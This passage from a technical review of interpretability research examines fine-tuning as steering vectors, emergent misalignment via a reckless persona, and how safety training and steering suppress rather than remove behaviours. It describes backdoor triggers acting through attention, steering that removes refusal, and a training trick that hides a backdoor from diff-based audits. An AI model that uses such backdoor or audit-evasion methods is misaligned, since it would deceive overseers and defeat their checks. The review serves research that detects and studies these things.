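| Rank-one LoRA on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from that LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A vector with constant strength worked nearly as well as one whose strength could vary with the input. A common direction alone would prove nothing, because a rank-one LoRA can only add multiples of a single vector b.

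### Steering towards a concept the model already has

Wang and colleagues explain these results with what they call a fuzzy hypothesis. The original model already represents the concept, and its circuits use that representation for many purposes, so fine-tuning only has to push the activations towards it. Once the codename activates "Tokyo", the existing weights can supply the country and the food. On this account, fine-tuning stores a link between the codename and Tokyo, and everything else the model says about the place comes from its original training. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, also explain out-of-context reasoning by associations between concepts, and argue that the same mechanism makes fine-tuned models hallucinate.

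The risk task supports the hypothesis best. Under the logit lens, the vector for safe choices mapped to words such as "cautious" and "limiting". Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan also found no sign of a separate mechanism for self-description. Removing the word "you" from the questions changed little, and the vector affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. A vector that pushes a model towards risk may make it both pick the risky meme and call itself risky, without the model using any record of its own behaviour.

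Bozoukov and colleagues also did not find a general direction for self-description. When they trained the same Qwen model on risk and on insecure code, the two sets of vectors had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Vectors from one task scored only 0.10 to 0.22 on the other task.

The cities and functions fit the hypothesis less well. Under the logit lens, the Tokyo vector gave high scores to meaningless fragments such as "teger". Adding the average activation for "London" minus the average activation for a codename is the obvious way to make the codename mean "London", and it works in early layers. However, the learned vectors pointed in very different directions from this difference vector. In the function task, a learned vector was no closer to the difference vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Retraining with a different random seed also produced a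 quite different vector.

The hypothesis could still be true despite these mismatches, because later layers may respond to only part of a vector. If a later layer responds only to the first coordinate, then (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect on it, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.04. But the hypothesis lacks its simplest evidence, a learned vector that matches the concept's own direction. A better test would compare the later activations that the vector produces with those that the word "Tokyo" produces.

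In the city and function tasks, the experimenters added the fixed, trained vector only at the codename's tokens, which is more like giving the codename a new embedding partway through the network than like shifting every activation. One vector was enough because each model had only one codename to learn. Adding the same vector at five codenames could not specify which city each one stands for, so the models of Treutlein and colleagues must have learned something more.

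### How a constant vector produces conditional behaviour

In a fourth task, Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The model had to choose the risky option if the trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. With a trained steering vector, the model did this with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though they added the vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger.

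Attention makes this possible. If we ignore normalisation, adding v to the last token's vector xᵢ changes a head's score for token j from xᵢᵀQxⱼ to

xᵢᵀQxⱼ + vᵀQxⱼ.

The vector v is always the same, but the second term depends on which tokens are in the prompt. Suppose ten tokens have equal scores, so each has a coefficient of 0.1. If one of them is the trigger and v adds 5 to its score alone, its coefficient rises to e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. The head now copies almost entirely from the trigger. If what it copies favours risk, the model picks the risky option. Without the trigger, the coefficients stay at 0.1 and the head behaves as before.

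Wang and colleagues tested this with activation patching, keeping the steering vector but restoring the original queries, the part of the attention score that comes from the last token. The trigger stopped working when they did this in all the later layers. The vector therefore acts through attention, but the experiment does not show that the trigger's own content points towards risk.

The backdoored models failed the out-of-context test, in which they were asked whether they had a backdoor. Both the LoRA and steering-vector versions scored below the original model. Since LoRA failed too, we can't tell from this result whether a fixed vector is too simple for the task. Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan suggest that Gemma 3 12B may be too small, or that earlier success with a larger model was partly luck.

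### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning pushes activations in the same direction on every text, comparing the fine-tuned model with the original should reveal what the training was about, even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, including the cake-baking story, from synthetic documents. Most of the others gave bad advice or hid a secret word in a guessing game.

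They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted these averages into words from the model's vocabulary, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding an average difference to the activations also made the model produce text like its training data. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

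An agent based on GPT-5 used these results and up to five test prompts to work out what each model had learned. It identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. An agent with 50 test prompts but no activation differences identified it for 39 per cent.

This experiment shows that the constant part of the difference contained enough information to identify the subject. Unlike the cosine test of Wang and colleagues, it doesn't show that the difference was the same at every token, because any two models have an average difference.

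Several results suggest that the constant part comes from narrow datasets rather than from fine-tuning in general. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them. Minder and colleagues replaced the component along the average difference with its value in the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary web text, the replacement lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, as we would expect if the shift were overfitting, but it did not do so in a Gemma model.

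Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, even with only one web sample for every ten fine-tuning documents. With equal numbers of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject of the fine-tuning. General chat training left little or no trace, and training on a broad specialist field left a partial one.

Mixing in web text also weakened the false facts in the Llama model. The Qwen and Gemma models kept the facts much better, even as the traces faded. A model can therefore hold an implanted fact without a strong constant shift towards its subject, which suggests that the fact and the shift are at least partly separate.

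When the trace of fine-tuning in the activations has faded, it may still be detectable in the outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recorded which words' scores rose most after fine-tuning at each position of ordinary text, then counted how often each word appeared in these lists. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. Both methods need fine-tuning to leave some trace on ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) largely defeated them by penalising a backdoored model during training for differing from the original model on such text.

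### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared full reinforcement learning on mathematics with steering vectors trained on the same reward for correct answers. This seems a hard test for a constant shift, because the trained models write long solutions that differ from problem to problem. To train the vectors, they froze all the original weights and added either one vector to the residual stream after each layer or a single vector after one layer. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with each token sampled according to its probability unless noted otherwise.

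| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 26.4 |
| One vector in every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| One vector, at layer 16 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.1 | 24.7 |

Adding vectors in every layer recovered about 97 per cent of the gain from full training in Qwen and 96 per cent in Llama. But always choosing the most likely token raised the original Llama's score by 9.8 points, two thirds of the 14.7 points that full training added. Much of Llama's improvement may therefore come from choosing tokens less randomly rather than from new skill.

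The vector at Qwen's last layer achieved about half the gain from full training, even though it can only change the scores of the next token because no layers follow it. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the original model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The word "Step" had a similar but weaker effect in Llama.

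One layer earlier, the vector worked mostly without changing where the model attended. If v is present at every token, an attention head's output changes by

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ M v = M v,

because the coefficients aᵢⱼ sum to one. The head passes on the same extra vector wherever it attends. In Qwen, this route through one head, together with the MLP and the direct effect on the next token's scores, accounted for the gain. The backdoor vector worked differently, because the experimenters added it only at the last token and it acted by changing the coefficients.

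When a vector is added earlier in the network, later layers turn it into partly different shifts for different tokens. In Qwen, one layer after the addition, each token's shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average shift. The similarity then fell over the next layers, in some cases to just above 0.3, before rising again near the end of the network.

The vectors also worked to some extent in related models. Vectors trained on Llama's base version gave the instruction-tuned version 74 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors. Transfer between Qwen models was less reliable, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the general instruction-tuned model worse.

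### What a constant shift leaves in place

A LoRA update that behaves like a constant shift changes the weights but leaves the model's earlier knowledge and habits almost intact, so a behaviour that disappears under such an update is only suppressed. Someone with the original model can estimate the shift from the difference in activations and subtract it. The closer the update is to a constant vector, the more completely the old behaviour should return. The shift is present in every context, but its effects depend on the prompt, as the backdoor shows.

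The reinforcement learning results do not establish that full training acts like adding one fixed vector. Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors separately and compared scores, but two models can reach similar scores through different changes. They did not test whether the fully trained weights add nearly the same vector at every token. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured what the LoRA update added, but only for updates to a single layer, each trained on one narrow task.

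The result also seems to depend on the kind of training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that extremely small updates often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning when large models are trained with reinforcement learning, but work less well for smaller models or other kinds of training. The forum post *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* compares steering vectors with a LoRA update for training a model to answer questions about activations. The steering vectors had about 1/600 as many parameters and nearly matched LoRA at finding a secret word, but did much worse on questions about fictional people.

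A single vector seems even less suited to storing many unrelated facts, such as the casts of 1,000 invented films, since the model must retrieve a different name for each actor. Minder and colleagues found little or no constant trace of the broad chat training that turns a base model into an assistant, so their results give no reason to think that this training works by adding one vector.

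## Narrow fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training may have taught the models something new or pushed them towards a concept they already had. The same two explanations are possible for fine-tuning that acts like one fixed vector.

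The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. Usually, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

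Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code with requests that presented it as teaching material for a security course. This largely prevented the broad misalignment, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned either.

### Three explanations

According to the first account, fine-tuning amplifies a stored persona. A model learns from its original training text to represent different kinds of author, including reckless and malicious ones. Insecure code written for no stated reason suggests such an author, so fine-tuning on it strengthens that representation, which then affects answers on every subject. If the user asks for the code as teaching material, it has an innocent explanation and no longer suggests such an author.

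The second account is that fine-tuning erodes earlier alignment training. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The base model, which had no alignment training, and the version trained on insecure code gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer. The aligned version gave it a much lower probability. Giordani also compared the gradients (the weight changes each training example would produce) for identical code under the two kinds of request, and found that gradients from different kinds were often unrelated or opposed. But Giordani first subtracted a mean from the gradients. If this was the mean over both datasets, even a small difference between the datasets would look like opposition.

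According to the third account, some of the weight changes that help a model write insecure code also affect unrelated answers. Many small side effects add up to broad misalignment, with no particular concept involved.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the reason for the broad generalisation an open question. Two studies of Qwen2.5 models provide the most direct evidence so far, because they intervene on a persona direction during training.

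### A persona found before the harmful training

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt and then processed that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The difference between the average activations,

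δ = h̄(reckless) − h̄(cautious),

reflects the description of the writer, because the words of the answer are identical.

Nadaf collected these differences for twelve pairs of prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions for each domain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, against 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.801), but only about 18 per cent of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, which suggests that the persona is more than a tone of voice.

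Next, Nadaf trained LoRA additions on risky financial advice. At layers 18, 24 and 30, the experiment replaced every activation h during training with

h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the persona subspace at that layer. This sets the persona component to zero. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for this and related interventions.

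| Intervention | With the persona subspace | With a random one | Without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out of activations during training | 0.0 | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| Project out of a trained model's activations while it answers | 17.7 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| Add to the untouched model's activations | 45.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Project out of the weight gradient during training | 26.6 | not tested | 26.7 |

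The 45.4 per cent figure comes from shifting activations along the main persona direction by 30 per cent of a typical activation's length. A 20 per cent shift made 5.6 per cent of answers misaligned. At 50 per cent, most answers were incoherent.

The first result also held for training on dangerous sports advice (0.0 against 25.9 per cent). The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's normal role as an assistant, so the projection might have worked by disrupting that role. When Nadaf removed the overlap first, misalignment was still zero.

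Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to form in this setting, but the trained model may also express the misalignment in other ways.

The random control has a weakness. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space contain on average less than 0.1 per cent of an activation's squared length, while the persona directions contain much more. Nadaf did not test four other directions that contain as much as the persona directions do.

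### Why the weight gradient gave a different result

Everything that a LoRA update BA writes to the residual stream is a combination of the columns of B. In the weight experiment, Nadaf removed the persona component from the gradient of B at every step:

∇B → (I − UUᵀ)∇B.

Here U spans the persona directions from all three layers. This should largely stop the new weights from writing along those directions, but the model became as misaligned as before.

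New weights can activate a direction without writing along it. Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, the second of which stands for the persona. The filter lets an early layer change only the first number, so the stream goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If an unchanged later layer adds the first number to the second, the stream becomes (1, 1) and the persona is active, although the new weights never wrote to it. Projecting the activations resets the second number to zero whichever weights produced it, and training gets no signal through it. Nadaf did not trace whether the model used such a route.

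The filter may also have blocked directions that training hardly uses. In three published models that had become misaligned after training on bad advice, only about 0.3 per cent of the weight change lay along the persona directions, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a random subspace of the same size. Nadaf found eight directions that the weight updates of these three models shared. In a new fine-tuning run, 17.1 per cent of the change in B lay along these eight directions, about a hundred times more than chance. Blocking them lowered misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, and made the model much worse at depicting bad characters on request. The weight result therefore depends on which directions the filter blocks.

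Three weight edits without further training also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the published models' weight changes, but this did not selectively reduce misalignment. In another, Nadaf projected the persona directions out of six matrices in the untouched model and then added the persona to its activations. Misalignment began at the same dose as without the edit. We should expect this result from the design, though Nadaf takes it as evidence of suppression. The edit changed matrices that write to the stream, while the test added the persona to the stream directly, where the later layers could read it as before.

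### What the successful projection removed

Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave reckless financial advice, as it had been trained to do, in about 90 per cent of the relevant answers. When trained with the persona projected out, it never gave this advice. The intervention prevented the broad misalignment but also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to produce.

The two outcomes are hard to separate, because reckless financial advice is misaligned and Nadaf scored both on the same alignment scale. Anything that makes answers more aligned in general lowers both scores. The projection might have blocked misalignment specifically or stopped the model from learning to play any bad character.

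The model may also have learned the advice in a form that works only while the projection is on. During training, the later layers received activations with no persona component. When Nadaf switched the projection off, the original component returned and may have made the model's answers more cautious. Nadaf reports no test of this model with the projection on.

Nadaf's evidence against the side-effects account is weaker than the projection results. The first training step on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers about 7 per cent more than the first step on the same code framed as teaching material, but a first step on harmless chat raised it more than either. After full training runs, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The teaching version,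 the control that made Betley and colleagues' result so informative, therefore did not work as a control in this model.

Nadaf also fine-tuned on a fixed amount of bad advice and insecure code spread over four domains. This raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained updates did, which Nadaf treats as evidence against mere accumulation. But the comparison reversed when Nadaf also took the probability of aligned answers into account.

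### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same code

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time after LoRA and 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The difference appeared in all four repetitions with new random seeds.

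They defined the persona direction as the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned answers, then measured its cosine with the overall shift in activations that fine-tuning caused. A positive cosine means that fine-tuning moved the model towards the persona. The table shows the results for LoRA updates of different ranks, with one training run per rank.

| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Cosine with the persona direction |
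|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning can build the skill directly. In support, they found that pushing the original model's activations towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code. It also lowered the loss on secure code by about 70 per cent as much, so most of this shortcut is not specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the same push made almost no difference.

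Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations in the same direction as insecure code did, and by about the same amount, so the negative cosine does not show that the model learned to reject the persona in response to insecure code.

Full fine-tuning can also misalign a model. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt propose that this advice is closer to broad misalignment than insecure code is, so a model can become misaligned while learning it even when it has enough capacity. However, their direct measurements of this distance separated the two datasets only weakly.

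The same experiments count against erosion as the main explanation. Drake and Eberstadt defined an alignment direction as the average difference between the instruction-tuned model and its base version. Every version they trained from the instruction-tuned model moved back along this direction by a similar amount, including those trained on secure code, which were hardly misaligned. The base model also gave misaligned answers 1.8 per cent of the time after LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, even though it had no later alignment training to erode. Erosion along other directions could still contribute.

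### Steering away from the persona during training

In a separate experiment, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice. While it trained, they steered its activations away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. Steering along random directions gave 15.5 to 19.4 per cent. They got the same pattern with each of three random seeds.

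They explain the increase as compensation. Suppose the model fits the medical advice best when the persona component of its activations is c, and steering subtracts s from this component. Training then has to raise the component to c + s before the subtraction to get the same result. When the steering stops, the component stays at c + s, which is higher than the c it would have learned without steering.

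A projection does not create this pressure. It sets the persona component to zero before the later layers receive it, so increasing the component does not reduce the loss. This could explain why Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment while steering in the same general direction made it worse. Nadaf attributes the contrast to the operation alone, pointing out that projection reduced misalignment from medical training in Drake and Eberstadt's own experiments. But that test used a larger model and applied the projection after training, so the operation was not the only difference.

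Drake and Eberstadt used projection during training in one experiment, with LoRA on insecure code. It reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while a random projection left them at 4.4 per cent. Here the model largely kept the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 10.4 per cent under the random projection. This may be because a model can write insecure code without adopting a reckless character, whereas giving reckless advice is part of that character.

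Changing the training prompts to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise worked even better, leaving no misaligned answers. But it also weakened the narrow skill more, reducing the share of insecure code from about 28 to 10 per cent.

### Training a model to state what it does not believe

Training data does not have to be harmful to make a model broadly misaligned. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems. The trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 per cent of the time when the training answers were mildly wrong, and over 60 per cent of the time when they were the most absurd. The models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions, but still assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in multiple-choice questions. So the correct answers were still accessible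 in the model, as the correct temperature of 350°F was after training on the false cake documents.

They then trained separate models on false versions of twelve facts, using two datasets for each fact. One came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the falsehood was true. The world descriptions caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts. Among models trained on the instruction-based data, misalignment was higher when a truth probe still favoured the real fact more strongly (correlation 0.96, excluding one outlier).

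Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the conflict between what a model says and what it still believes causes the misalignment. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in wording, and answers written under an instruction to mislead may contain other signs of dishonesty. Persona directions detected the falsehood in both datasets but did not predict which would cause more misalignment. A persona can therefore be part of the mechanism even if persona directions are not a good way to screen training data.

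### One persona or several

The two Qwen2.5 studies make a good case that harmful fine-tuning can reuse a concept the model already stores. Nadaf found the persona subspace in a model without harmful training and produced misalignment by adding it to the activations. Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. They could also detect the persona in the base model's activations, with an AUROC of about 0.89. Nadaf started from an instruction-tuned model, so that experiment could not show whether the persona existed before alignment training.

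*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in four open models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In Gemma 3 27B, increasing a feature that normally responds to attempts to make the model drop its restrictions produced 62 per cent misaligned answers. In misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B, decreasing a different feature brought the rate of misaligned answers close to 1 per cent. Fine-tuning had therefore suppressed the aligned behaviour in those models without removing it.

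The findings of both Qwen2.5 studies may also not generalize. Nadaf trained one 14-billion-parameter model, always with LoRA, and the main results come from openly bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt's comparison shows that the training method can determine whether insecure code causes misalignment at all, so Nadaf's findings may not extend to full fine-tuning. Low-rank training on insecure code had little effect in Drake and Eberstadt's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, with misalignment at or below about 2 per cent, so their main contrast may be specific to the 32-billion-parameter model. The misalignment rates behind that contrast are also low.

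They also disagree about how unified the persona is. Nadaf found that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from four kinds of training after rescaling the activations, so that directions in which all activations vary strongly would not dominate. They found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27. For financial and sports advice, rescaling reduced the cosine from 0.57 to 0.04. Some of the apparent agreement between personas may therefore come from directions in which all activations vary strongly.

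Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice increased its misalignment. Li and colleagues instead predict misalignment from how close a question's activation in the original model is to the average for the training data. The closer it was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

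This shows that the effect is uneven across contexts, but it doesn't rule out a stored persona, since questions similar to the training data might activate the persona more strongly. Nadaf's results also varied by question, from no misaligned answers on some to nearly half on others. The prompt format also matters, as Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA model gave 4.8 per cent misaligned answers in the plain format used for training and 2.1 per cent in the usual chat format.

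Neither Qwen2.5 study measured how much Nadaf's subspace overlaps with Drake and Eberstadt's direction. Nadaf derived the subspace from descriptions of a writer, while Drake and Eberstadt derived the direction from misaligned answers, so the two may capture different parts of what both papers call a persona.

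## Training over a steered behaviour, and what safety training changes

Drake and Eberstadt steered a model's activations during training and switched the steering off afterwards. Developers can also write steering into the weights, but other people may then train the steered model further. Glass, Tucker and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that this further training can bring back the old behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact. Similarly, research on ordinary safety training has found that it changes a model's behaviour a great deal but its weights hardly at all.

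### Short answers after further training

Glass and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found a direction for brevity by comparing activations on prompts with and without a request for a very short answer. They used the rank-one update described earlier to amplify this direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream, with a separate strength for each layer.

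Next, they trained all the weights of the steered models further, using SFT on 262,144 examples of general instructions in one set of runs and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the other. They measured the length of answers to 300 questions that invite long explanations, each followed by a request for a brief summary.

Steering cut the mean length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The mean was 68.6 tokens after SFT and 59.4 after RLHF.

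| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then SFT | Steered, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The models varied widely around the SFT average. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, SOLAR lost all of it, and Qwen lost about 70 per cent, although that was only 10 tokens.

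Further training can shorten answers even without steering. RLHF lowered the unsteered models' mean answer length to 95.9 tokens. Steering originally shortened answers by 47.1 tokens, but after RLHF the steered models' answers were only 36.5 tokens shorter than the unsteered models' answers. Steering therefore lost roughly a fifth of its effect under RLHF, which a comparison with the original models before RLHF does not show. Glass and colleagues report this unsteered control for the brevity behaviour only under RLHF, so SFT itself may have caused some of the extra shortening in the two larger Llama models.

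### The return of refusal

In a second experiment, steering against refusal lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. Training then raised the rate to 61 per cent with SFT and 7 per cent with RLHF. By Glass and colleagues' measure, steering lost 69 per cent of its effect under SFT and 2 per cent under RLHF.

This does not show that SFT undoes steering and RLHF preserves it, because the two kinds of training used different data, and SFT ran for 1,024 steps against about 420, at ten times the learning rate. Roughly 260 of the SFT examples, or about 0.1 per cent, demonstrated a refusal for the model to imitate, while RLHF discouraged harmful answers only through the learned reward. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods and suggest that a steered behaviour fades when the training data runs counter to it. That would explain why refusal returned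 more than long answers did under SFT, but they did not test it by varying the share of refusals. Their suggestion also does not explain why SOLAR's long answers came back completely, since few examples ran counter to brevity.

Refusal returned quickly, which suggests that steering had suppressed it without removing it. The evidence would be stronger if we also knew how much the same 260 examples would teach a model that had never learned to refuse, a baseline like the one Deeb and Roger wanted for unlearning.

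### How much of the edit came back

SFT might have restored refusal by reversing the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues looked at the row dᵀW, which lists how strongly each input to a matrix W writes along the steering direction d. Their vector recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_steered‖).

The ratio is 0 if further training leaves the length of this row unchanged and 1 if the row returns to its original length. It averaged 0.004 over 20 runs, which means training reversed 0.4 per cent of the edit. It stayed below 0.02 even in runs where the old behaviour had returned completely.

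Because the ratio compares only lengths, it can be close to zero even when training has changed the row. Suppose the original row is (1, 0) and steering lengthens it to (1.5, 0). If training then produces (1.4, 0), ρ is 0.2. If it instead produces (1.5, 0.1), the row has changed by the same amount, but ρ is about −0.007.

Training did in fact change the row for d, by about 2.9 times as much as it changed rows for random directions. Glass and colleagues therefore used a second measure. Let E be the change that steering made to the weights and U the change that further training made. The fraction of the edit that training reversed is

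−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. This fraction was 0.09 per cent on average and never more than 0.79 per cent, so the main finding holds for the matrices they edited.

The result is less surprising given how little the weights moved. The change along d was on average 1.2 per cent of the original row's length. If an edit is as large as the original row, a change of that size can reverse at most about 1.2 per cent of it, even in exactly the opposite direction. The experiment therefore shows that small weight changes can restore a behaviour, but not that the edit remained when training could easily have reversed it.

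### Routes around an intact edit

A matrix's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so further training can cancel an edit's effect without changing the edited matrix. In the earlier worked example, amplification produced a matrix W' with rows (1, 2) and (0, 2), which changed the output for the input (0, 1) from (2, 1) to (2, 2). If further training makes an earlier layer output (1, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), W' produces the original output (2, 1) again, even though the edit is still fully in place.

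Later layers could also learn to respond differently to d, or the behaviour could return along another direction. Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices that write the outputs of attention and the MLPs, and they did not trace how the behaviour returned. They suspect the restored behaviour no longer depends on d. Steering the retrained models along d again would test this.

A model can also lose an edited fact without any change to the edited weights. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning often weakened knowledge edits, especially in smaller models and when the fine-tuning updated every weight. Training only the layers that the edit had not changed was one of the more effective ways to remove it. After losing an edit, the model sometimes gave an answer that was neither the edited fact nor the original one.

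### Preference training that leaves toxic features in place

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of alignment training. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let P be the probability that the model now gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability it gave before training, and let N be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss is

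−log σ(β log P − β log N),

where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as P rises relative to N.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium to make it less toxic. They first trained a linear probe for toxicity and found MLP values (columns of W₂) that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these values promote insults and swear words. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Yet every weight matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic values hardly changed.

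What changed was how strongly the model activated them. DPO had shifted the residual stream away from the keys that trigger the toxic values. Much of this shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero, so a small change in its value reaches the stream with the opposite sign. For example, if 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and training changes each value by −0.01δ, together they add

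1,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01δ) = δ.

The model can therefore make a large shift out of changes that are tiny in each neuron.

When Lee and colleagues enlarged seven of the toxic keys, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. The toxic values could therefore still produce toxic text. But enlarging these keys might make any model more toxic, so the test does not show that DPO had reduced toxicity mainly by reducing the values' activation.

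A later study that Lee co-wrote, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), found that it had not. Yang and colleagues took four models that had not undergone DPO and set the activations of their 256 most toxic neurons to the levels seen after DPO. This reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, and about 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction after DPO, and the others contributed more.

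Yang and colleagues then did the same with the neurons whose contribution had fallen. They sorted these neurons into four groups by whether a neuron's value points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

| Model | Original | After DPO | All four groups set to their DPO levels |
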